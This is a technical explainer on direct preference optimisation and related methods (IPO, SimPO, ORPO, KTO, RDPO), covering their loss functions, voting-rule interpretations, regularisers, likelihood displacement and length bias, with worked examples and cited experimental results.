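Whether DPO's loss has a finite minimum depends on which answers judges preferred to which others. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) applies a condition that Ford proved in 1957. The condition uses a graph with an arrow from one answer to another whenever at least one judge preferred the first. DPO's loss has a unique finite minimum if you can get from any answer to any other by following the arrows. In the three-answer dataset, no arrow leads to a, so widening a's lead always lowers the loss.

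In CoVal, an OpenAI dataset, about 17 people on average ranked four answers to each prompt, and 1,320 of the 1,399 prompts meet the condition. A dataset with one verdict on one pair of answers per prompt never meets it. With such a dataset, only early stopping or conflict with what the model is learning from other prompts limits DPO.

### DPO ranks answers by average win rate

Azar and colleagues use log-odds ΨPO to explain DPO's behaviour. The two agree when the Bradley-Terry model holds, but a four-answer example from the same paper shows how far they can differ when it doesn't. The first four columns of the table below give the probability that each row's answer beats each column's. The averages assume a uniform μ and count an answer against itself as a tie. The last column gives the implicit rewards that minimise DPO's loss on this table, shifted to sum to zero.

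| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average win rate | Average log-odds | DPO's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 0.4975 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| Answer 2 | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 0.3775 | −1.15 | −0.54 |
| Answer 3 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.4375 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Answer 4 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 0.6875 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The first three answers form a cycle, in which 1 usually beats 2, 2 usually beats 3 and 3 usually beats 1. Answer 4 beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, IPO picks answer 4 while DPO picks answer 1. They attribute DPO's choice to answer 1's 99% win rate against answer 2, which heavily skews the preference towards answer 1.

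The result for DPO doesn't follow from this table. Write s(y) for the implicit reward, and suppose that the dataset compares all pairs equally often. Setting the derivative of DPO's average loss with respect to s(y) to zero gives

average over y′ of σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = average over y′ of p(y ≻ y′)

The left-hand side is the average win rate that the implicit rewards predict for the answer, and the right-hand side is its actual average win rate. With the rewards of the possible rivals fixed, the left-hand side is an increasing function of s(y), and it is the same function for every answer. An answer with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher implicit reward. This holds whether or not the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the loss has a finite minimum.

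Answer 4 has the highest average win rate, so DPO must rank it first. The 99% entry can't change that, because even if answer 1 beat answer 2 every time, its average win rate would be only 50%, against 69% for answer 4. The plotted result may come from different numbers, or from training data that didn't compare all pairs equally often.

With the printed numbers, averaging log-odds doesn't put answer 1 first either, since its average of 0.60 is less than 0.82. Log-odds ΨPO would rank answer 1 first if it beat answer 2 more than about 99.6% of the time. At 99.9%, for example, answer 1's average log-odds would rise to 1.18, while IPO's and DPO's rankings would stay the same. The explanation that Azar and colleagues give for DPO's choice would fit log-odds ΨPO on a slightly more extreme table.

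ΨPO with log-odds and DPO are therefore different objectives when the Bradley-Terry model does not hold. Log-odds ΨPO averages the log-odds, so one very lopsided comparison can outweigh all the others. If answer 1 always beat answer 2, log-odds ΨPO would give answer 1 every time, even though answer 1 loses three quarters of its comparisons with answers 3 and 4. DPO would still have a finite solution, with answer 4 ranked first. One unanimous pair is enough to make log-odds ΨPO fail, whereas DPO fails only when some group of answers beats the rest and never loses to them. RLHF behaves like DPO here because its reward model minimises the same loss.

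DPO and IPO rank the answers here in the same order but give them different probabilities. At τ = 0.1, with a uniform reference policy, the DPO policy produces answer 4 about 99.98% of the time and the IPO policy produces it 78% of the time. The same value of τ therefore pulls the policy towards the reference policy much less strongly in DPO than in IPO.

### When the Bradley-Terry model holds

These distinctions disappear when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Wills and colleagues prove that it holds exactly when their triangle test is met, meaning that the log-odds around every triangle of answers add up to zero. They add up to 6.8 around the first three answers in the table, and the methods disagree there, as expected.

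Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if developers draw the winner from one distribution and, independently, the loser from another, the data always fit the Bradley-Terry model. An answer's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. Developers who take winners from a strong model and losers from a weak one, as in Delta Learning, can therefore ensure that the Bradley-Terry assumption holds.

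The score measures how much more typical an answer is of the strong model than of the weak one, which may or may not correspond to quality. If the weak model would never produce the strong model's answers, the score gap is infinite, and DPO has the same problem as it does when judges are unanimous.

Pukdee and colleagues show that when the model doesn't hold, fitting it still finds the closest available match, as DPO does when the policy is too limited to express the true reward. The fit is therefore a reasonable summary of the comparisons, but the top-scoring answer may not be the one people would want on reflection.

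### Training as an election

Ranking by average win rate is a familiar voting rule, the Borda count, which dates from the eighteenth century. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, and the candidate with the most points wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by Borda count when the data compare all pairs equally often. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend this to DPO and note that IPO uses the same quantity as its objective. (If some answers turn up as rivals more often than others, the win rates change, and the ranking can change with them.)

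This ranking is by implicit reward, so a top-ranked answer can still be rare if the reference policy almost never gives it.

The Borda count can produce rankings that a developer might not expect. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the remaining 10%, who all value A at 0. Everyone values answer C at 2. A has the highest average value, at 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C. It also beats both rivals by 60% to 40%. But B has a higher average win rate, 60% to A's 57%, because it beats C by 90% to 10%, even though C is the first choice of only 10% of people. RLHF, DPO and IPO would therefore all rank B first.

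A comparison records which answer a person prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises mostly high-income students on college admissions. Most would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The few students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

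No method can fully solve this with anonymous comparisons alone. Suppose that half of all judges value B at 3 more than A, and the other half value it at 1 less. On average, B is better by 1. In a second population, half value B at 1 more and half at 3 less, so A is better by 1. Both populations split evenly when asked to choose, so their data look identical. The problem arises when groups disagree about particular answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people differ only by random noise that affects every answer in the same way, then under mild conditions ranking by win rate gives the same order as ranking by average value.

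A compromise answer can also win. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups of readers: one strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium-length ones. Long and short summaries have the higher average value, but medium ones have the higher win rate, about 50.2% against 49.9%. A small enough τ would turn this tiny difference into a large difference in what the model writes.

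The judges don't have to be different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset from Anthropic in which labellers judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't show which criterion was used for each pair. The researchers then tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels. This isn't strong evidence for the Borda count in particular, because almost any way of mixing the two criteria would give a rate between the other two. Better evidence comes from a small synthetic experiment, in which the learned scores followed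 the Borda count closely and differed from the average values.

The match with the Borda count applies to the order of the implicit rewards but not to the trained policy's probabilities. Holliday and colleagues compare DPO with a standard probabilistic version of the rule, in which each Borda point multiplies an answer's probability by a fixed factor before rescaling. Under both rules, if a judge moves an answer up in a ranking and changes nothing else, that answer doesn't become less likely. Both rules also give the same result regardless of the order in which developers train on two sets of rankings, provided the policy from the first stage serves as the reference policy for the second.

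Adding a judge who ranks an answer first can make that answer less likely under DPO, but never under the probabilistic Borda rule. This can happen under DPO if, for instance, the new judge gives second place to an answer that the other judges had ranked low and that the reference policy strongly favours. In one CoVal example with τ = 0.1, adding a judge who ranked an answer first cut its probability from 87% to 27%.

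For most CoVal prompts, removing a single judge hardly changes DPO's result. Among the prompts where it does, 14% to 20% had a reversal of this kind at τ = 0.1, depending on the base model that supplied the reference policy. These reference policies often gave nearly all the probability to one of the four answers. With a uniform reference policy, Holliday and colleagues found only negligible reversals. When they trained real models on the same rankings with DPO, nearly all the predicted reversals appeared.

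## Choosing the loss function and the regulariser

DPO and IPO both train on the log-ratio margin h between two answers, and they differ only in the function they apply to it. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write both losses as one formula. Training minimises the average over the dataset of

f(τ h(y_w, y_l))

where f is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero, so a policy that still equals the reference policy can lower its loss by favouring the winner. Developers can choose f separately from the rest of the method. They can also change the penalty, drop the reference policy, do without pairs, or collect labels that show how much better the winner is.

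### The loss applied to the margin

Tang and colleagues treat reward modelling as a classification problem, in which the model predicts which of two answers wins. Statisticians already had many losses for such problems, and replacing the difference in rewards with τh turns each of them into a way of training a policy. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss, familiar from support vector machines, gives a version of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). For any loss f, the optimal policy is the one that RLHF would reach with a reward model fitted using the same f.

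The table shows how fast each loss falls as the scaled margin τh grows. A negative number means the loss pushes the margin back down. The last column gives the scaled margin at which a single pair settles if 90% of judges choose the same answer.

| Loss | f(z) | Push at −5 | Push at 0 | Push at 2 | Push at 5 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 2.2 |
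| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 12 | 2 | −2 | −8 | 0.8 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 148 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.007 | 1.1 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0001 | 2.2 |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, because doubling a loss has much the same effect as doubling the learning rate. (The squared loss here aims for a margin of 1/τ, twice the target that Azar and colleagues use, so the same τ restrains the policy less.)

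Under DPO, the gradient with respect to the scaled margin is about one seventy-fifth as large at a margin of 5 as at 0, where a new pair starts. Under the hinge loss, the gradient is zero once the scaled margin reaches 1. The squared loss reduces margins that exceed 1, and its gradient at 5 is four times as large as at 0, so a few pairs that have overshot can account for much of the training update.

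Suppose that the policy favours the better answer by a scaled margin of 5, but the dataset has the pair's labels reversed, so the margin for that pair is −5. DPO pushes at almost its full strength, about 150 times as hard as it would for a correctly labelled copy. The exponential loss pushes 148 times as hard as it does at zero, so a few bad labels can dominate training. The Savage loss pushes only a twentieth as hard as it does at zero, which makes it robust to bad labels, but it also pushes weakly on correctly labelled pairs that the policy gets badly wrong.

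The losses also differ in how their minimisers depend on disagreement between judges. The Savage loss, like DPO's loss, is minimised at the log-odds of the preference. The hinge loss, which SLiC uses, is minimised at 1 whether 51% or 99% of judges agree. SLiC can therefore learn which answer most judges prefer, but not how large the majority is.

Most of these differences fade when the policy is close to the reference policy. For small margins, the average loss for any smooth f is approximately

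f(0) + f′(0) τ E[h] + ½ f″(0) τ² E[h²]

The second term rewards favouring the winners, since f′(0) is negative, and the third penalises large margins. The balance between them depends on τ times the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)|, and this ratio is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss. DPO therefore needs about twice the τ of the squared loss to stay equally close to the reference policy, or four times the τ in Azar and colleagues' formulation of IPO.

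This penalty on h² covers only answers in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that the KL penalty, by contrast, has the same gradient as a squared penalty averaged over answers sampled from the policy. In their summarisation runs, the two penalties rose together when τ was large but were much less closely related when τ was small.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Changing the penalty changes the formula that turns a policy into a reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a general class of penalties called f-divergences. Each is the average of a convex function k(u) over answers from the reference policy, where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and k(1) = 0. KL is the case k(u) = u log u. If the best policy gives every answer some probability, the reward equals τk′(u) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. That constant cancels when two answers to the same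 prompt are compared, as Z(x) did, so developers can replace log u with k′(u) in the DPO loss and leave the rest unchanged.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation. Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty, k(u) = ½(u − 1)², to it. This replaces log u with u + log u, a one-line code change. The logarithm is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, where the formula for the reward fails.

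Suppose that the reference policy gives a bad answer once in 100,000 times and a good one otherwise, and that a faulty reward estimate scores the bad answer 1 higher than the good one. At τ = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the bad answer's odds by about 22,000 and gives it 18% of the time. Under χPO's penalty, the factor is about 9, and the bad answer appears 0.009% of the time. The drawback is that χPO limits a rare answer just as much when it really is better.

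Huang and colleagues' guarantee uses a coverage coefficient, which is the average of u over a policy's answers. The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and over 3,000 for the KL-trained policy in the example. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the compared answers come from the reference policy, the number of comparisons χPO needs to match a given policy depends on that policy's own coefficient. Guarantees for DPO are usually weaker because they depend on the largest coefficient of any policy the model can express. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve the stronger guarantee for general preferences, which need not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

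In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a chi-squared penalty to tighten their theoretical bounds, but find that it can make training numerically unstable. A likely reason is that u can become very large. If each of an answer's 200 tokens becomes 5% more likely, log u is about 10, but u is over 17,000.

### Dropping the reference policy or the pairs

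SimPO (simple preference optimisation) needs no reference policy, which saves running a second model during training. With |y| for the number of tokens in an answer and γ for a fixed margin, its loss is

−log σ(τ log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − τ log π(y_l|x)/|y_l| − γ)

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes SimPO as DPO with a constant in place of the reference policy, plus a margin and a correction for length. A constant reference policy treats every token sequence as equally likely, so the implied KL penalty favours random text over fluent text. In SimPO, τ therefore no longer measures a pull towards a good model. Only the starting point, the learning rate and the length of training keep the policy near where it began.

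The length correction weakens the theory further. DPO's reward formula relies on probabilities that add up to one, but SimPO's per-token averages do not. If a 10-token answer has an average log-probability of −1 per token and a 200-token answer has −0.9, SimPO scores the longer answer higher, although the model is e^170 times as likely to write the shorter one. The correction may still be useful because it removes an incentive based on length alone. Developers who want a compromise can use α-DPO, which gives SimPO at α = 0 and DPO at α = 1, according to *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026).

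ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives its loss as

−log π(y_w|x) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l)), where odds(y) = π(y|x)/(1 − π(y|x))

The first term trains the model to imitate the winner, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. Imitation stops the winner's probability from collapsing, but it pulls the policy towards the dataset's winners rather than an existing model. ORPO therefore lacks DPO's guarantee that the optimum balances reward against distance from the reference policy.

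KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) keeps the reference policy but doesn't need pairs. It needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, such as a user's thumbs up or down, and it weights the two kinds separately. Z(x) doesn't cancel, because there is no second answer to subtract. KTO instead compares each answer's log-ratio with an estimate of how far the policy has moved overall, which it treats as a constant when computing gradients. *Explicit Preference Optimization* points out that training therefore doesn't strictly minimise the stated loss, which could in principle prevent convergence. KTO also can't learn which of two good answers is better unless the labels distinguish them.

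### Labels that show how much better

A verdict doesn't distinguish a narrow win from a clear one. Viano and colleagues add this information through the rating gap g, the winner's rating minus the loser's. Their first method, RDPO, minimises

−log σ(τ(h − cg))

where c sets how far to trust the ratings. A pair with a wide gap has to reach a larger margin before its push fades. They prove that with the right c, RDPO's error bound is of the same order as DPO's when the ratings are poor and smaller when they are accurate. Choosing that c requires some idea of how accurate the ratings are.

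A second method, ML-RDPO, adds (g − τh)²/(2V) to the DPO loss, where V is the assumed variance of the noise in the ratings. The added term gives the scaled margin a finite target even when every judge agrees. The method also works when only some pairs have ratings.

Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and had a Claude model compare their answers with GPT-4's on two benchmarks. RDPO came first in three of the six tests and second or third in the others. In a separate test, swapping the two answers' ratings in up to 30% of the pairs hardly affected RDPO at c = 10 but quickly made it worse at c = 40.

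The results are weaker evidence about combining ratings with verdicts than they seem, because UltraFeedback derives its verdicts from its ratings. ML-RDPO's derivation assumes that the verdict and the rating gap are independent given the prompt and the two answers, but in UltraFeedback the gap determines the verdict. At V = 0.01, the value the team selected, a pair with a gap of 1 settles at a scaled margin of 1.003, so the method fits the ratings almost exclusively.

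People can also grade a comparison directly, for example as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Llama 2's developers required larger score margins for stronger preferences, using hand-set values of 3, 2, 1 and 0. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead fits the boundaries between grades to the data. Suppose "better" covers score differences between 1.5 and 3. If the reward model scores one answer 2 points above the other, the chance that a judge says "better" is σ(3 − 2) − σ(1.5 − 2), or 35%. Training raises the probability of the grade the judge gave.

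In Afsharrad and colleagues' tests on three models, two datasets and two benchmarks, the version with symmetric boundaries had the highest overall score in 7 of 12 cases. On one benchmark, a Llama reward model trained with this version made 282 errors, compared with 433 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and the average score gap in those errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Some of the drop in the gap may reflect smaller scores in general, because the method penalises large boundaries. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models, and only outline how the same loss would work for DPO.

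### Separating the loss from the model of human choice

DPO's derivation ties its logistic loss to the Bradley-Terry model. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory of proper losses to show that this tie is unnecessary. A loss on a predicted probability is proper if its average is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Log loss and squared error are both proper.

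The framework combines a penalty, a choice function F that turns a difference in scores into a preference probability, and a proper loss on that probability. In the Bradley-Terry model, F is σ. The main theorem shows that, for any strictly increasing F and any training loss that always falls as the margin grows, some proper loss applied to the probabilities from F gives exactly that training loss. Developers can therefore choose a training loss without committing to the Bradley-Terry model.

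The training loss doesn't have to be convex either. The Savage loss, for instance, is the squared error (1 − σ(z))² on a Bradley-Terry probability. Tang and colleagues list it as convex, but it is concave at scaled margins below about −0.7. The theorem doesn't cover IPO's squared loss, because that loss rises again once the margin passes its target.

The framework also allows judges to abstain, which offers a way to interpret SimPO's margin, γ. With γ = 1, two equally good answers each win with probability σ(−1), or 27%, and the remaining 46% of judges abstain. The framework leaves less freedom in choosing the penalty. KL is the only penalty that meets its conditions if each answer's contribution depends only on that answer's own probability. Zhou and colleagues accept that χPO falls outside the framework.

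Training with a loss that is compatible with a choice model may not recover that model's scores. Preference training applies the same function to a pair whichever answer wins, and for a given rate of agreement, this function alone decides where the margin settles. At 90% agreement, the logistic loss brings τh to 2.2, whereas a choice model based on the normal distribution gives a score difference of 1.28. Developers who believe the normal model can still train with the logistic loss, but τh won't equal that model's score difference.

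Zhou and colleagues tested three non-convex losses against the exponential loss on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The non-convex losses had win rates of 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0%, averaged over two runs. These results show that non-convex losses are usable, but give little evidence that they are better.

### Which methods belong to one family

In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi claim that DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO are all special cases of ΨPO. (GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning method that scores each new answer relative to others for the same prompt.) However, Azar and colleagues apply Ψ to the preference probability, while Raheja and Pochhi apply it to the scaled margin, which gives Tang and colleagues' f(τh) instead. The survey's theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC, with no derivation for the other methods.

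| Method | Is it a case of f(τh)? |
|---|---|
| DPO | Yes, exactly |
| IPO | Yes, exactly, after rescaling τ |
| SLiC | The hinge term is, but the original method has a uniform reference policy and an extra supervised term |
| SimPO | Only with a uniform reference policy and answers that all have the same length |
| ORPO | No, because it uses odds and adds a supervised term |
| KTO | No, because it scores answers one at a time |
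| GRPO | No, because it learns from scores of newly written answers |

The SLiC entry follows the original loss as Liu and colleagues give it. GRPO has a looser connection to Azar and colleagues' version of ΨPO, because with g(y) as the score it could optimise that objective in the same way that PPO optimises the RLHF objective.

### Whether the choice matters in practice

Tang and colleagues compared six losses on a summarisation task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. They trained each policy for 20,000 steps at a range of τ values. With every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the peaks were similar. The squared loss and a truncated version of it did best when τ was about 1, and the others when it was about 10. Comparing the losses at a single τ could therefore have made equally good ones look very different.

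Raheja and Pochhi nevertheless recommend SimPO as the default. In the results they collect for Llama-3-8B, SimPO scores 31.5% on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test that corrects for response length. ORPO scores 26.3%, DPO 25.1%, IPO 24.8% and KTO 23.6%.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), a more controlled study, found no such advantage. It compared eight methods, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. The researchers gave every method the same supervised fine-tuning stage, added a scaling parameter to those that lacked one, and tried at least six values of it with four learning rates. They ran the main tests on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and further tests on Mistral and Qwen models with up to 14 billion. After tuning, every other method did about as well as DPO or worse.

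Whether the loss compared the two answers or scored each separately mattered more than whether it used log-ratios or odds, which made little difference. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO's comparison term depend on the difference between the two answers' scores, so anything that raises both scores for a prompt cancels out. The other four methods push the winner's score up and the loser's down regardless of the gap between them, so they also have to fit differences between prompts that are unrelated to preference. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference in performance to these prompt differences, and find that it appears mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. They did not test KTO, but it also scores answers separately and may have the same weakness.

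Viano and colleagues tried five values of RDPO's extra parameter on one model, but kept τ at 0.1 for most of the methods they compared it with. Some of RDPO's lead could therefore disappear under the kind of search that Gorbatovski and colleagues ran, although ratings do give RDPO information that the other losses can't get from verdicts. The data may matter more than any of these choices. Raheja and Pochhi cite experiments by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while replacing DPO with PPO improved them by 2.5%.

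## Why the preferred answer can become less likely

Because DPO's loss depends only on the margin between two answers, it can fall even while the winner becomes less likely. Suppose τ = 0.1 and training lowers the winner's log-probability by 2 and the loser's by 6. The margin h rises from 0 to 4, and the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513, but the model is now about seven times less likely to give the winner. Raising the winner's log-probability by 4 and leaving the loser's unchanged would have produced the same loss.

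In practice, the preferred answer often becomes less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO sharply lowered the likelihood of both the chosen and the rejected answers, on test data as well as training data.

Some of the fall may be unavoidable. *MaPPO* (2025) reports that Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO must lower the likelihood of chosen answers. Over answers drawn from the reference policy, the average of log(π/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. In the earlier example, where a policy moved from an even split to 90% and 10%, that average is −0.51, even though one of the two answers became more likely. The conclusion holds only if the chosen answers are typical of what the reference policy writes, for instance because the developers first fine-tuned it on them. Otherwise the chosen answers can become more likely while other answers become less likely.

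### Where the probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as training that reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers. When some answers become less likely, others must become more likely. The paper calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

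Their simplest experiments used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with single-token answers. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

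A model has a vector for each token, and a token's score (its logit) is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the state in the direction of the difference between their vectors. In a simplified example, the vectors have one dimension, which measures how negative a word is, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. "No" minus "Never" is −1, so the state moves away from negation. Each unit of movement adds 1 to the score of "Yes", and subtracts 1 from "No" and 2 from "Never". A model that starts at 85% "No", 10% "Never" and 5% "Yes" ends up at 24% "No", 0.4% "Never" and 76% "Yes" after two units. The margin between "No" and "Never" has risen by 2, so the loss has fallen even though "No" has become less likely. Real vectors have many more dimensions and change during training, but Razin and colleagues prove that the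 preferred answer's probability tends to fall more when the two tokens' vectors are more closely aligned.

They then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt. A judge model identified refusals, which counted as better than other answers, and a reward model broke ties. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so most of the training pushed down one refusal in favour of another, much like "Never" and "No".

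For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). Write H_w for the sum of the model's internal states over the winner's tokens, and H_l for the same sum over the loser's. The score is

⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

The score is high when the sum of the losing answer's hidden states points in a similar direction to the winning answer's sum and is at least as large. The team trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of this score. The winning answers' likelihood fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Similarity of wording, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the falls.

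### Pushing down an answer that is already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a second mechanism, the squeezing effect. To make a token less likely, gradient descent lowers its logit and raises the logits of all other tokens, each in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table compares steps of the same size applied to two different tokens, with the logits free to move independently.

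| Token | Before | After pushing down C | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.9% | 88.4% |
| B | 8% | 3.8% | 9.4% |
| C | 2% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Pushing down C, which was already rare, more than halves the probability of B. If B begins a good answer, the model becomes less likely to give that answer. Pushing down A makes both B and C more likely.

DPO also pushes the winner up, and this can cancel the effect. If the winner and the loser are single tokens at the same position, the parts of the two gradients that affect other tokens cancel exactly, and the winner always gains if the logits can vary independently. Longer answers diverge after the first few tokens. From then on, DPO pushes the loser down in contexts where no push on the winner offsets it, and those changes can spread to similar contexts.

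Ren and Sutherland tested this on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 training pairs. During DPO, the winners, the losers, rephrasings of both and several other kinds of text all became less likely. But the total log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position along the winning answers rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). This concentration of probability may explain why models trained this way sometimes repeat phrases. According to *3D-Properties* (2024), developers typically run DPO for only one epoch, so the effect should usually be weaker.

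### Why it matters who wrote the loser

The risk of squeezing is greatest for losers that the model would rarely write, which often come from a person or another model. A loser that the model wrote itself usually starts out more likely, so training can push it down for longer before it becomes extremely rare. In a toy model, *3D-Properties* found milder side effects when both answers came from the model being trained. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, also traces squeezing to "easy negatives", losers that the model is already unlikely to produce.

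A different weakness of self-generated pairs is that a model's answers to the same prompt are often alike. The models in the refusal experiment wrote both answers themselves and still became less safe. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled answers from a range of models, the preferred answers became more likely and refusal rates did not fall. Both the source of the answers and the source of the labels had changed, so either could explain the improvement. The greater difference between the answers is the likelier cause, since filtering out similar self-generated pairs also solved the problem.

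Pairs also interfere with one another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single pair made the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The step also made answers with meanings similar to the winner's more likely, but had almost no effect on unrelated answers. When many pairs contributed to the updates, these effects on other answers could combine to make a winner less likely.

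### Models that still rank the pairs wrongly

Training can raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's and still leave the winner less likely than the loser. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which a model gives the winner a higher probability than the loser. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. The table gives results for one of these datasets, AlpacaFarm, alongside the median accuracy that perfect training would achieve over a range of τ values.

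| Model | Accuracy | With perfect training | Accuracy per token | With perfect training, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Length helps explain why accuracy can fall below the 50% expected from guessing. Winners are usually longer than losers, and longer answers have lower total probabilities. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length removes most of this disadvantage. The accuracy figures for perfect training are probably too high, because Chen and colleagues replaced unanimous verdicts with almost unanimous ones. These still justify very large margins, but agreement among a few judges is weak evidence that nearly everyone would agree.

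Much of the problem comes from the reference policy. If its log-probability for the loser is higher than for the winner by c, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the margin h reaches c, which requires a DPO loss of at most −log σ(τc). At τ = 0.1 and c = 20, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127. If 80% of judges prefer the winner, perfect training stops at the margin of 13.9 calculated earlier, below the 20 needed. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's preference data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point.

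*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gradient can also weaken too early. At τ = 1, if the reference policy favours the loser by 3 and the current policy favours it by 1, the gradient weight is only 0.12. At τ = 0.1 it would still be 0.45, so this matters mainly when τ is large or the reference policy is badly wrong. The paper's method, HyPO, treats the reference policy as neutral on pairs where it favours the loser. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks. However, HyPO no longer aims at RLHF's solution.

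A model can get better at ranking answers without producing better ones. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

### Why answers get longer

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a small change to every token has a larger total effect on a longer answer. If a model has a 1% chance of stopping after each token, its answers average 100 tokens. Halving that chance doubles the average length and raises the log-probability of continuing after each token by about 0.005. A 200-token winner continues 100 more times than a 100-token loser, so the margin between their log-probabilities rises by about 0.5. Pairs with a longer loser have the opposite effect, but if winners are longer on average, training favours longer answers overall.

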